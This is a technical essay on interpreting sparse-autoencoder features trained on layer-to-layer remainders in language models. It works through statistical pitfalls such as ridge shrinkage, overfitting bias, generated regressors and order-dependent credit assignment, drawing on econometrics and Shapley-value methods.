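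Broad concepts can also lose some of their parts and keep others. Lynam and colleagues point out that when a scale mixes several kinds of items, partialling may remove the variance of only some of them. In their study of 696 prison inmates, scores on aggression and psychopathy scales bore little resemblance to the same scores after partialling. "Portuguese" is also a mixed concept. An early layer could predict the parts that depend on spelling and leave word order or verb forms in the remainder. The layer-8 feature from the opening example might then respond to Portuguese grammar, or to sentences whose first words could equally have been Spanish.

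### The remainder and the layer's own update

The remainder, as the opening section noted, differs from the layer's own update, $h_2 - h_1$, but the two are related in a simple way. The best affine prediction of $h_2$ from $h_1$ is $h_1$ itself plus the best affine prediction of the update. Subtracting that prediction from $h_2$ cancels $h_1$, which leaves

$$\text{remainder} = \text{update} - \text{best affine prediction of the update from } h_1$$

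This is exact for ordinary least squares.

For a concept with strength 1 before the layer, the two quantities can differ in either direction:

| What the layer does | Update | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the concept alone on every token | 0 | 0 |
| Doubles it on every token | 1 | 0 |
| Erases it on every token | −1 | 0 |
| Nearly always doubles it, but leaves it alone on this token | 0 | about −1 |

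The method counts the linear changes in the second and third rows as inheritance. In the last row, the layer has not changed the concept, but a remainder feature may still be active.

Doubling and erasing seem to be common. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's update and the residual stream it is added to. A negative cosine suggests that the layer is erasing existing features, and a positive one suggests that it is strengthening them. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine is briefly positive at the start, mostly negative through the rest of the first half, and abruptly turns positive around the middle. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same sequence in Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the change from negative to positive usually between 60% and 75% of the way through the network.

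These results don't show how much of the strengthening an affine map could predict. An affine map can predict a doubling that happens on every token, but not one that depends on context in a nonlinear way, and the cosine is positive in both cases. Csordás and colleagues also warn that new features won't show up in the cosine if a layer writes them while erasing or strengthening others. It is reasonable to infer that remainders leave out much of what late layers do, but these results don't establish it.

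*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) scores how well a linear map predicts each layer's activations from the previous layer's, with 1 being perfect. The scores were around 0.99 in models such as GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM, but considerably lower for the update alone, which is the activation minus the previous layer's activation. These findings are compatible because the remainder, the part the linear map fails to predict, is the same in both cases, and only the total variance it is compared with changes. If the remainder has 1% of the activation's variance and the update has 2%, the map explains 99% of the activation but only half of the update. A score of 0.99 for the activation therefore doesn't mean that the layer's update is linear.

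For image generators, Yeung and colleagues compared the fitted prediction with plain differencing, which assumes that each activation repeats the last. At the later steps, differencing explained 57.4% of the variance and the fitted prediction explained 66.5%, so about a fifth of the variance left by differencing was predictable. Their Stable Diffusion activations are already updates, the output of one layer minus its input, and the prediction runs between denoising steps. The remainder is therefore the part of a layer's update at one step that its update at an earlier step does not predict.

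Other methods also keep some linear computation outside the sparse features. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict the output of a layer's feed-forward network from its input. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a direct linear path from input to output, which makes the prediction more accurate without lowering the features' interpretability scores. Linear computation can then bypass the sparse features, and the paper leaves a closer analysis of that path to future work. A researcher who reads only the features of such a model or of a ReSAE gets no description of the linear part.

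### Mapping a feature back to activation space

A remainder feature has a direction, and researchers who want to use it on the model need to know what that direction means for full activations. Let $u_i$ be the feature's weights in block $i$ after undoing the rescaling. Its direction in the full activation at each step is then

$$\phi_1 = u_1, \qquad \phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

where $W_i$ predicts step $i$ from the step before. The constants drop out because a direction is a difference between two activations. A feature with weight only in block 3 has no direction at steps 1 and 2, the direction $u_3$ at step 3, $W_4u_3$ at step 4 and $W_5W_4u_3$ at step 5. For Stable Diffusion, Yeung and colleagues fit a separate map at each of 64 positions in the image, so one feature has 64 such sequences.

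Layer ReSAE works the same way. In Pythia-1.4B, where the selected layers are 0, 6, 12 and 18, an active feature in the layer-6 dictionary adds its own direction to the reconstruction at layer 6, and the fitted maps pass that contribution on to layers 12 and 18. The maps also pass on any error at layer 6.

At its own layer, the feature's direction needs no conversion beyond the rescaling. In the complaints example, the feature points in the direction of B, as an ordinary "complaint" feature would. The two differ only in when and how strongly they are active. A researcher who compared the dictionaries by the cosine between their feature directions would find a perfect match and miss the change of meaning.

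The directions at later layers require more caution. Each $W$ summarises what tends to occur together across a sample of inputs, which is not necessarily cause and effect. In the example, $W$ maps A's direction to whatever carries A forward plus half of B's direction, because harsh words and complaints often occur together. Adding A's direction to the early activation might not make the model treat the sentence as a complaint. Poduval and colleagues suggest that the affine map shows how a linear intervention at one layer affects the next. The map only predicts that effect, and one has to check the prediction by running the model.

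Yeung and colleagues plot how similar a feature's direction stays from step to step. They note that the similarity remains high after the feature's main step partly because the fitted maps carry the direction forward.

### Which quantity a label should describe

Lynam and colleagues argue that researchers must decide whether a conclusion concerns the original scale or the partialled one. Researchers face the same decision when they label remainder features. A label meant to predict when the feature is active should describe the remainder, such as "complaint, beyond what the earlier layer predicts" or "more Portuguese than expected". To claim that the activation contains a complaint, researchers need the full activation, with the prediction added back.

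Adding the predictable part back also accounts for the rest of B's strength. On a token with both concepts, B's full strength of 1 is the sum of 0.1 from the constant, 0.5 from A through the fitted map, and only 0.4 from the feature for B. On a token with A alone, the map still contributes 0.5, and the opposite feature has to cancel both that and the constant. The dictionary attributes everything the two concepts share to the earlier one, just as the regression with a residualized variable attributed the shared part to the intact variable.

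To decide whether to label a feature "B" or "unexpected B", a researcher could sort the texts that contain concept B by how strongly the earlier layer predicts it. A feature for B should be about equally active across these texts, while a feature for unexpected B should weaken as the prediction gets stronger. This test needs only the fitted map and a labelled set of texts.

Yeung and colleagues leave the meaning of their features open, and the image features they illustrate would be good candidates for such a check. They looked at the six images that activated each feature most strongly. For a feature that acts early in denoising, all six showed a woman as the main subject, and for one that acts late, all six showed necklaces on display busts. The late feature may respond to necklaces in general, or only to necklace detail that the previous step's activation did not predict. Of the eight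 late features they examined, only this one had top images that shared an object. That could be because features of a remainder are hard to name from a list of examples, or because the last denoising steps deal with fine texture.

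## Errors that an estimated prediction passes on

The examples so far have treated the prediction as exact. In practice, a researcher estimates it from a sample of tokens, and its errors end up in the vectors that the SAE learns from. Econometricians have studied such two-stage estimates since at least the 1980s, usually to estimate a single coefficient accurately. Many of their results also apply to remainders, but most of their guarantees don't extend to the dictionary an SAE learns.

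### Explaining a remainder with ordinary labels

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem lets a researcher residualize the predictor alone, but not the outcome alone. Accounting researchers often residualize only the outcome. They regress a firm's accruals (the part of its earnings that is not cash) on the factors that normally explain them, treat the remainder as the part that managers chose, and then regress that remainder on a suspected cause. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018), in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, show that the usual version of this procedure gives biased coefficients and standard errors, which can lead to false positives and false negatives. The size of the bias depends on the correlations between the regressors.

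Dixon (2021) shows in *Biases from Non-Simultaneous Regression with Correlated Covariates* that, for two regressors with correlation $\rho$, the second step estimates $\beta_2(1-\rho^2)$ instead of $\beta_2$. In the earlier worked example, where the correlation is 0.8, regressing $y$ on $X_1$ leaves $X_2 - 0.8X_1$. Regressing that remainder on the intact $X_2$ gives a slope of 0.36, although the true coefficient is 1. The slope is too small because the first step removed the shared part from $y$ but not from $X_2$.

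Dixon's own example is the exploding stars that astronomers use to measure cosmic distances. Some analyses first correct each star's brightness for the shape and colour of its light curve, then use the remaining differences in brightness to estimate a correction for the mass of its galaxy. The correlation between shape and mass is only −0.25 to −0.37 in the five datasets. Even so, Dixon's simulations imply that the two-step mass correction should be 1.1 to 1.3 times as large in four of them and about 2.1 times as large in the fifth.

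The bias can also be upward. In Masschelein's simulations in *Generated Independent*, adding the first-step variable to the second regression, or residualizing both sides, restored the one-step slope exactly. But when the second step included another control correlated with both variables, the two-step estimate was too high on average.

An interpretability researcher repeats this procedure by regressing a remainder on ordinary concept labels. In the complaints example, harsh words (A) and complaints (B) have a correlation of 0.5. The remainder averages 0.6 on complaint tokens and −0.15 on the others, so its slope on the raw complaint label is 0.75. Adding A to the regression raises the slope to 1. If the correlation were 0.8, the slope on the raw label alone would be 0.36, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that a direction that tracks complaints is only loosely related to them.

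The value 0.75 correctly describes how much larger the remainder is on complaints than on other text, but it is too low as an estimate of how much the remainder changes with B among tokens that have the same earlier activation. To estimate that, the researcher has to control for the earlier activation or residualize the label on it too.

This repair is incomplete for an actual feature because its strength can't fall below zero. If the negative remainders in the example become zeros, the slope on the raw label is 0.6, and controlling for A raises it only to 0.7. In *On the Use of Absolute Residuals as Dependent Variables in Accounting Research*, Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2023) find a similar bias when the outcome is a nonlinear function of a remainder, and they propose separate solutions for it.

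Using the remainder as a predictor, as a probe does when it predicts a label from remainder features, is safer, but adding other predictors can easily remove this protection. *Controls, Not Shocks* (Lloyd and Manuel, 2024) examines a method in which economists subtract the part of interest-rate changes predicted by central-bank forecasts, then estimate how prices respond to the remainder. If the second regression includes extra controls, such as past inflation, its slope can differ from the one-step slope because the controls partly undo the first-stage subtraction. In the paper's data, this difference accounts for much of a puzzling finding that prices rise soon after a rate increase. A probe that combines remainder features with raw features from another layer could have the same problem.

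### What a penalty leaves behind

Poduval and colleagues fit their maps by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to the squared error. Suppose the earlier activation has variance $s^2$ along one of its principal directions, and let $k$ be the penalty per observation. If $a$ is the least-squares coefficient for that direction, ridge regression estimates

$$a_{\text{ridge}} = a\,\frac{s^2}{s^2 + k}$$

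and a fraction $k/(s^2+k)$ of the part carried forward stays in the remainder. That is 1% when $s^2 = 99k$, half when $s^2 = k$, and 90% when $s^2 = k/9$.

A concept can have low variance because it is faint or because it is rare. A concept that has its own direction and appears with strength 1 on a share $p$ of tokens has variance $p(1-p)$. With $k = 0.001$, a concept present on half of all tokens leaves 0.4% of its carried-forward strength in the remainder, while one present on 1 token in 10,000 leaves 91%. Averaged over all tokens, the amount left by the rare concept is tiny, so it would hardly affect explained variance. But on the few tokens where the concept occurs, the remainder contains it at nearly full strength. SAE training favors directions that are strong on a few inputs and absent elsewhere, so the SAE could well give this concept its own feature. A researcher would then label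 the feature correctly but wrongly conclude that the concept was new at that layer.

This calculation probably overstates the problem for many concepts. Under superposition, rare concepts share directions with common ones, and the common ones add variance that helps the regression find the right coefficients. The residual stream also carries rare and common concepts forward by the same addition. We don't know how much leaks in layer ReSAE, because Poduval and colleagues do not report their penalty.

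One remedy would be to predict the layer's update instead of its whole activation. This makes no difference with ordinary least squares, as the previous section showed, but it does with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients toward zero. For a concept that the model copies forward unchanged, the correct coefficient is 1 if the target is the activation and 0 if the target is the update. Shrinkage makes the coefficient of 1 too small, which leaves some of the concept in the remainder, but it doesn't change the coefficient of 0, so predicting the update leaves none. If the model doubles the concept, predicting the update leaves only part of the added amount in the remainder.

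### Fitting and subtracting on the same tokens

A regression fits the tokens it was estimated on better than it fits new ones. With $p$ coefficients and $n$ independent tokens, the variance of least-squares remainders on the fitting sample is about $1 - p/n$ times what it would be if the coefficients were known exactly. On new tokens, it is about $1/(1 - p/n)$ times that value if the activations are roughly Gaussian.

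Suppose a researcher fits the map on 3,000 labelled sentences, each with one activation of 2,048 numbers. The remainders have 32% of the variance that the true map would leave on those sentences, and 315% on new ones. An SAE trained on the remainders from the original sentences would receive inputs with about ten times the variance when run on new sentences.

Layer ReSAE is far from this situation. Poduval and colleagues fit each map on 500,000 tokens. Activations have 2,048 numbers in Pythia-1.4B and 3,584 in Google's Gemma-2-9B, the other model they study. Each coordinate's regression therefore has about 244 and 140 tokens per coefficient, respectively. By the formula above, estimation error adds about 0.4% and 0.7% to the remainder's variance. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so 500,000 tokens carry less information than 500,000 independent draws. But even if they carried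 only a tenth as much, estimation error would add only about 4% and 8%.

Rare concepts are again the exception. A concept that occurs on 1 token in 100,000 appears about five times in the calibration sample used to fit the regression, but about 5,000 times in the SAE's 500 million training tokens. Training the SAE for longer doesn't average out the slight error in the regression matrix, because the same matrix multiplies every earlier activation.

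Using the same data for both stages causes a separate problem. A flexible first stage fits some of the noise in its sample, and that noise then biases the second stage's estimate. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) calls this overfitting bias and demonstrates it with simulations of 1,000 observations in which a treatment has no effect on the outcome. The first stage predicts the treatment from 200 variables, only six of which matter. When boosted trees, a common machine-learning method, made predictions for the same observations they were trained on, the average estimated effect was 0.37 and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value of zero.

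The remedy is cross-fitting, in which the researcher splits the data into, say, five parts, fits the first stage on four of them, and calculates remainders only for the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every observation a remainder from a model fitted without it. In the simulation, cross-fitting brought the average estimate to −0.02, and 96% of the intervals contained zero.

Poduval and colleagues get the same protection more simply, by fitting the map on a held-out calibration set. Cross-fitting is most useful when observations are scarce, and collecting more activations only requires running the model on more text. A single map is also more convenient than five slightly different ones, since the method has to add the prediction back later. With either approach, all the activations from a document should go into the same part of the split. Ahrens and colleagues likewise advise keeping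 repeated measurements of the same person in the same part.

### When the first stage supplies an input

In 1984, the econometrician Adrian Pagan introduced the term "generated regressor" for a predictor estimated by an earlier regression. According to Hahn and Ridder's *The Asymptotic Variance of Semi-parametric Estimators with Generated Regressors* (2010), the term covers both predictions and remainders, and Pagan worked out how much uncertainty they add to later coefficients. Tests that ignore the first stage's sampling error are biased even in large samples, so a 1985 paper by Murphy and Topel, reprinted in 2002 as *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, gives corrected standard errors. Chen, Hribar and Melessa report in *Standard Error Biases When Using Generated Regressors in Accounting Research* that the usual formula understates the standard error more when the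 generated variable is less precise.

Pagan found that the usual formula does work for testing whether the coefficient is exactly zero. Lloyd and Manuel argue that for remainders the usual standard errors are often too large, because the second regression omits first-stage variables that help to predict the outcome. Since the usual standard errors can be either too large or too small, a researcher who relates remainder features to labels is probably safest resampling whole documents and refitting everything each time. Retraining an SAE for every resample would take a lot of compute, but refitting only the affine map takes little and would at least show which features are sensitive to that map.

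*Automatic Locally Robust GMM with Machine-Learning-Generated Regressors* (2023) notes that no correction is needed when the first stage's error shrinks faster than the second stage's sampling error. A first stage fitted on a much larger sample would come close to this. Layer ReSAE does the opposite, fitting its map on one calibration token for every 1,000 SAE training tokens. Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so an average over all the training tokens could inherit an error from the map about 30 times as large as the average's own sampling error, though both could still be small.

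An inaccurate map is hard to notice from the reconstruction, because subtracting a prediction from an activation and adding it back returns the original activation, however bad the prediction was. The map's errors affect how the method divides the activation into inherited and new parts, and a high explained variance is not evidence that this division is right.

A larger error arises when researchers use the dictionaries to replace a model's activations. During training, the method predicts the later activation $h_2$ from the true earlier activation $h_1$. During replacement it has only the reconstruction $\hat h_1$. Leaving out the rescaling, Poduval and colleagues give the later SAE the input

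$$u = \tilde h_2 - (W\hat h_1 + c)$$

where $\tilde h_2$ is the activation that arrives at the later layer after the earlier replacement. Let $e = h_1 - \hat h_1$ be what the earlier SAE failed to rebuild, and let $\delta = \tilde h_2 - h_2$ be the change that the replacement causes at the later layer. Substituting both into the equation gives

$$u = r + We + \delta$$

where $r$ is the remainder on which the SAE was trained.

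If a researcher supplies the later activation from an unmodified run, $\delta$ is zero and the SAE receives $r + We$, so anything the earlier dictionary omitted looks new. The error matters most when the layers are closely related. In the earlier example, where each layer is a single number with variance 1, assume the earlier SAE misses 10% of the variance. At a correlation of 0.8, the passed-on error has variance 0.064, which is 18% of the true remainder's variance. At a correlation of 0.95, the share rises to 93% because a better prediction leaves a smaller remainder.

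The two extra terms can cancel when the model continues running from the replaced activation. Poduval and colleagues point out that when a replacement changes the later activation mainly through the fitted affine relationship, the subtraction removes that change. In that case, $\delta$ is close to $-We$. But $W$ captures only a correlation, so the model may respond differently. Attention also brings in the effects of replacements at other tokens, which $\hat h_1$ at this token cannot account for. The subtraction leaves the difference between the model's actual response and the one $W$ predicts.

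This error changes how active the features are during replacement but not what they represent, because the SAE learned them from remainders of true activations. If a researcher trained the later SAE on $u$ instead, its dictionary would partly learn what the earlier dictionary missed, and the features counted as new at this layer would include some that were only missing from the earlier dictionary.

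### How flexible the prediction should be

The nonlinear computation that an affine map leaves in the remainder stays there in an altered form. Suppose P and Q are independent concepts, each present on half of all tokens, and a later layer works out whether both are present. The best affine prediction of "both" is $0.5P + 0.5Q - 0.25$:

| | Predicted "both" | Actual "both" | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
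| P and Q | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Only one of them | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Neither | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The remainder has a third of the original variance and no longer represents "both". It is as high when P and Q are both absent as when both are present, so a feature that followed it would mark tokens of either kind.

A small neural network could predict "both" perfectly from P and Q and leave no remainder. Nonlinear leftovers are possible: in a study of molecules, nonlinear probes recovered information that a linear subtraction had removed. But a researcher may want to credit the later layer with combining P and Q. Poduval and colleagues acknowledge both risks and say that their experiments do not settle where the boundary should be.

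More data won't settle which part of an activation counts as new. A transformer computes each activation from the earlier activations of the same token and, in a language model, of the tokens before it. A predictor that had access to all those activations and was flexible enough to copy the computation would leave no remainder at any layer. Researchers therefore define what counts as new when they choose the type of predictor, and a more accurate prediction doesn't necessarily bring them closer to a correct set of features.

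### Why orthogonal estimates do not protect a dictionary

Econometrics has a well-developed method for using flexible first stages safely, but it starts from a different kind of problem. In a standard case, an outcome $Y$ depends on a treatment $D$ and on controls $X$:

$$Y = \theta D + g(X) + \text{noise}$$

The researcher wants to estimate the single number $\theta$ and is not interested in the function $g$, which is unknown and possibly complicated. One approach is to estimate $g(X)$, subtract it from $Y$, and regress the result on $D$. Another is to predict both $Y$ and $D$ from $X$, subtract each prediction, and regress the remainder of $Y$ on the remainder of $D$. If the first-stage estimates are perfect, both approaches recover $\theta$.

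They behave very differently when the predictions are imperfect. The table reuses the worked example, with $X_1$ as the control, $X_2$ as the treatment and a true coefficient of 1, assuming that every first-stage slope is too small by the same percentage, much as it would be under a ridge penalty.

| Shortfall in first-stage slopes | Subtract $g(X)$ from $Y$ | Residualize $D$ only | Residualize both |
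|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.080 | 1.376 | 1.022 |
| 5% | 1.040 | 1.195 | 1.006 |
| 1% | 1.008 | 1.040 | 1.0002 |

When the researcher residualizes both sides, halving the first-stage error cuts the bias to about a quarter, because the bias depends on the product of two errors. In the other columns, the bias falls only by about half. The middle column shows that researchers who rely on the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem can't safely skip residualizing the outcome when the first stage is shrunk or comes from another sample.

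Statisticians call the property behind the last column Neyman orthogonality, after Jerzy Neyman. Let $m(W;\theta,\eta)$ be the expression whose average should be zero at the true $\theta$, where $W$ now stands for the data and $\eta$ for the first-stage functions. The condition is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\mathrm{E}\big[m(W;\theta_0,\,\eta_0+\lambda(\eta-\eta_0))\big]\Big|_{\lambda=0}=0$$

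In words, a small error in the first stage, in any direction, has no first-order effect on the equation that determines $\theta$.

Double/debiased machine learning, which Chernozhukov and others introduced in 2018, combines orthogonality with cross-fitting. Orthogonality limits the damage from first-stage bias, and cross-fitting prevents the first stage's errors from depending on the observations in the second. Ahrens and colleagues find in simulations that neither is reliably sufficient alone. Schäper (2025), in *Residualised Treatment Intensity and the Estimation of Average Partial Effects*, notes that regressing the unadjusted outcome on what is left of the treatment after subtracting a machine-learned prediction can give the right answer as the sample grows, but the estimate may converge too slowly for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid.

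Residualized outcomes need a correction too. In *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning*, Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas (2026) use machine learning to adjust Spanish incomes for age, then estimate how much of the country's income inequality comes from circumstances such as family background. Treating the adjusted incomes as observed data overstated that share by up to 15% compared with their orthogonal estimate. They stress that cross-fitting alone does not remove this first-order error.

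The guarantees also require a reasonably accurate first stage, commonly one whose error falls faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 observations that benchmark is 0.1, and the product of two such errors is 0.01, about the size of ordinary sampling error. Ahrens and colleagues warn that standard machine-learning software may not achieve this rate, and that sensible choices of method can lead to different conclusions. In *Disentangled Double Machine Learning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation*, Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that double machine learning stayed biased on a partly synthetic benchmark with known effects. The treatment remainder was still related to the outcome's leftover error, a sign that the first stage had not removed all it should have.

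This theory does not cover dictionary training. The theory requires a target, such as $\theta$, that researchers define before they look at the data and that a known equation determines uniquely. Each SAE in layer ReSAE has 65,536 features, and nobody can say in advance what any of them should be. Training may also reach different dictionaries from different random starting points, so there is no single correct answer for an estimate to approach. Above all, the theory treats the first stage as a nuisance whose true form does not depend on the researcher's choices, whereas for remainders, a different first stage defines a different target.

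A researcher can use double machine learning once training is over. They freeze the map and the dictionary, pick one feature and one label, and ask how the feature's strength differs with the label when the earlier activation is held fixed. The map's errors are then part of the feature's definition. On fresh text, they predict both the feature's strength and the label from the earlier activation, with cross-fitting, and regress one remainder on the other. This would avoid the one-sided comparison that reduced a slope of 1 to 0.36.

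It can't help when the earlier activation determines the label, as is nearly the case for Thai. Texts with the same early activation would be nearly all Thai or nearly all not Thai, which leaves almost no variation from which to estimate how a later feature responds to Thai.

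## How the order and choice of layers decide which layer gets the credit

Even if a researcher could estimate every prediction without error, they would still have to choose which layers to include and which goes first, and both choices affect the result. In the worked example, where $y = X_1 + X_2$ and the correlation is 0.8, the variance of $y$ is $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.8 = 3.6$. The last 1.6 exists only because the two variables are correlated, and the data alone do not determine which variable it belongs to.

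### Dividing the shared variance

Researchers usually divide the explained variance by sequential sums of squares. They add variables to a regression one at a time and credit each with the increase in explained variance. If $X_1$ goes first, it explains $\operatorname{cov}(X_1, y)^2/\operatorname{var}(X_1) = 1.8^2 = 3.24$. $X_2$ then adds 0.36, the variance explained by the part of $X_2$ that $X_1$ does not predict.

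| Order | Credit to $X_1$ | Credit to $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ first | 3.24 (90%) | 0.36 (10%) |
| $X_2$ first | 0.36 (10%) | 3.24 (90%) |
| Average of the two orders | 1.80 (50%) | 1.80 (50%) |

Residualizing a later layer on an earlier one corresponds to the first row. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, shows that the first variable receives both the shared 1.6 and part of the variance that the second variable would contribute by itself, here 0.64 out of 1.

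In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed the average in the last row, and Grömping lists several researchers who later reinvented it. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each member of a team with the average amount they add over all the orders in which the team could have assembled. Seven layers have 5,040 possible orders, but the calculation needs only the explained variance of each of the 128 subsets of layers.

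Averaging can credit a variable whose coefficient is zero. If $y$ equals $X_2$, $X_1$ still gets 32% of the credit. Grömping defends this because $X_1$ may have affected $y$ through $X_2$, and regards averaging as a precaution for when the causal structure is unknown. A rival method weights the orders so that variables with zero coefficients get no credit. That would be a poor rule for layers, because a model computes its output from its last activation, so earlier layers would tend to get no credit for anything they had passed on.

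A related problem arises when researchers add control variables to see which of them explains a relationship. Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, shows that the answer depends on the order in which they add them, and derives a decomposition that doesn't. The contribution of control $k$ is

$$\delta_k = \Gamma_k\,\beta_k$$

where $\Gamma_k$ is the slope of the control on the variable of interest, and $\beta_k$ is the control's coefficient in the regression that includes everything. In the worked example, adding $X_2$ lowers the coefficient of $X_1$ from 1.8 to 1, and the formula gives that difference as $0.8 \times 1$.

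*How much do Covariates Matter?*, a guide to the statistics package PyFixest, applies Gelbach's formula to 4,165 observations of American wages. Men earned 0.474 log points more than women, and the gap fell to 0.410 after controlling for education, experience, occupation, industry, year and ethnicity. Ethnicity accounts for 0.038 of the fall if it is added first and 0.022 if it is added last. Gelbach's formula gives 0.023 regardless of order. An interpretability researcher could use the formula to ask which later layers account for the relationship between an early feature and the model's output. But every coefficient $\beta_k$ comes from the full regression, so the result still depends on which layers that regression includes.

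Order also matters outside linear regression. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2025) note that when inputs combine nonlinearly, their measured contributions often depend on the order in which the analyst sets them to zero. They recommend a form of the Shapley value that can also divide credit among groups of inputs.

### The case for crediting the earlier layer

Economists have argued for decades about when a researcher may impose one order on the variables. Sims (1980) modelled six quarterly series for the United States and West Germany, predicting each from past values of all six. The prediction errors, or surprises, were correlated across series. Sims had to make them uncorrelated to follow the effects of one at a time, and wrote that "There is no unique best way to do this." He chose an order that started with the money supply and ended with import prices.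 A surprise in the money supply could therefore affect all six series immediately, while a surprise in import prices at first affected only import prices.

In his survey *Structural Vector Autoregressions*, Kilian (2011) objects that such an order imposes a causal chain instead of finding one, so the researcher has to justify it with outside knowledge. Trying every order doesn't remove that need, because the orders can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose a demand shock raises price by 1 and quantity by 0.5, while a supply shock of the same size lowers price by 0.5 and raises quantity by 1. The effects cancel, so price and quantity are uncorrelated and both orders give the same answer, that each shock moves only one variable, when in fact each moves both.

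We know much more about the order of causes in a transformer than in an economy. Within one pass through the network, layer 6 finishes before layer 12 starts, so layer 6 can affect layer 12 but layer 12 can't affect layer 6. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The paper is about causal relationships among a model's inputs, but the rule extends naturally to layers. The 50/50 split was justified by uncertainty about the order, but in a single chain of layers the order is known and only one qualifies, so the split is 90/10 again. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) gives a reason to prefer this rule to the ordinary average, which may fail to distinguish two variables when one is a function of the other.

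This is a good argument for never crediting a later layer with something it merely received, but it doesn't show that everything two layers share passed from one to the other. Kilian describes a similar gap in economics. Researchers assume that Canada's economy is too small to affect American interest rates, but a common factor may drive both. Two activations at the same token also have a common cause, the text. Layer 12 might use attention to work out a sentence's language from other tokens, even though layer 6 already held that information at the current token. The subtraction credits layer 6 with the shared information, even if layer 12 would have reached the same result without it.

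The forward order also leaves some components tied. Attention heads, which carry out attention within a layer, work in parallel, as do the computations at different tokens. *shapr* (2025), a software package for Shapley values, handles ties by grouping variables of equal standing. The order holds only within a single pass. When a model writes text, its late layers determine the next token, which the early layers then process in the next pass.

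The meaning of the credit also depends on the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that asymmetric Shapley values treat intermediate variables inconsistently, depending on whether the outcome is an effect of the variables or a cause of them. A model's output is an effect of its activations, while the language of a text is a cause of them. Suppose layer 12 only passes on what it received from layer 6. It then gets no credit for either outcome. That seems right for the language of the text, since layer 12 added nothing, but it could mislead for the output, which may depend entirely on layer 12 passing the information on.

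### Which layers are in the chain

Even when the order of the layers is known, researchers still have to choose which ones to include. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), those who train probes typically either follow a rule of thumb, such as preferring middle layers, or try every layer. Trying every layer takes a lot of compute when each one needs its own dictionary. Poduval and colleagues define their chain over a chosen subset of layers but do not say how to choose it.

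The complaints example shows what is at stake. Suppose layer 6 represents only harsh words (A), layer 12 works out whether the sentence is a complaint (B), and layer 18 carries B forward unchanged. A and B have a correlation of 0.5, so A predicts 25% of B's variance. Treating each layer as holding just that one number, the credit for B divides as follows:

| Layers selected | Forward order: 6 / 12 / 18 | Average over all orders: 6 / 12 / 18 |
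|---|---|---|
| 6, 12 and 18 | 25% / 75% / 0% | 8% / 46% / 46% |
| 6 and 18 | 25% / – / 75% | 12.5% / – / 87.5% |
| 12 and 18 | – / 100% / 0% | – / 50% / 50% |

With all three layers, complaints appear to originate at layer 12. If the researcher drops layer 12, they appear to originate at layer 18, although the network is the same and layer 18 only copied. Dropping layer 6 instead gives layer 12 all the credit, including the part that harsh words could have predicted. Averaging over orders removes the dependence on order but not on the set of layers, and it divides the credit equally between the layer that computed B and the layer that copied it.

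The same shift could occur in real experiments. Poduval and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B on layers spaced four, six or eight apart, always starting at layer 2. A concept that became linearly readable at layer 5 and stayed readable would count as new at layer 6, 8 or 10, depending on the spacing. They compared overall scores across the three spacings, but not which layers individual concepts moved to.

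For the first selected layer, the method subtracts only the average activation, so that layer's dictionary gets credit for everything the layer holds, including information computed in earlier layers. For example, if the chain started at layer 12, spelling information would appear to originate there.

In the chain 6, 18, a remainder feature at layer 18 supports the claim that something became linearly predictable after layer 6 and no later than layer 18. It doesn't justify crediting layer 18 alone, because the researcher did not sample layers 7 to 17, where the change may have happened. Adding layers between 6 and 18 to the chain narrows the range.

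### Concepts that fade and return

So far, each concept has stayed readable once it appeared. If a concept stops being readable in a later layer, which layer gets the credit also depends on whether the researcher predicts each layer from only the previous selected layer or from all earlier ones.

Suppose a linear probe can read a concept perfectly at layer 6, not at all at layer 12, and perfectly again at layer 18. If we predict each of these layers only from the one before it, we credit the concept to layer 6 and again to layer 18, for a total of 200%. Sequential sums of squares never exceed 100%, because they account for every variable already entered. If we predicted layer 18 from layers 6 and 12 together, the remainder would contain none of the concept.

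A network can keep a concept in a form that linear probes can't read. Let the concept $C$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $S$ be a random sign unrelated to $C$. If layer 12 holds $S$ and $S \times C$, neither is correlated with $C$, and no affine map of the two can predict it. A later layer that multiplies them recovers $C$.

Something like this fading and recovery seems to happen. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained affine probes to recover the input token from each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built to compare texts. The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar dip for reasoning in Gemma-2-2B, where the probe score is below its layer-0 level from layer 6 to layer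 14 and recovers at layer 15. A chain that selected layers 0, 10 and 18 could count some of the recovered information as new at layer 18.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives a more extreme case, also in Gemma-2-2B. When the task was to continue a sequence, a nonlinear probe could recover the right answer at layer 1. The logit lens, a linear reading that applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate activation, failed until layer 19. A linear map trained for the purpose might succeed earlier, so the 18-layer gap probably overstates what an affine first stage would miss.

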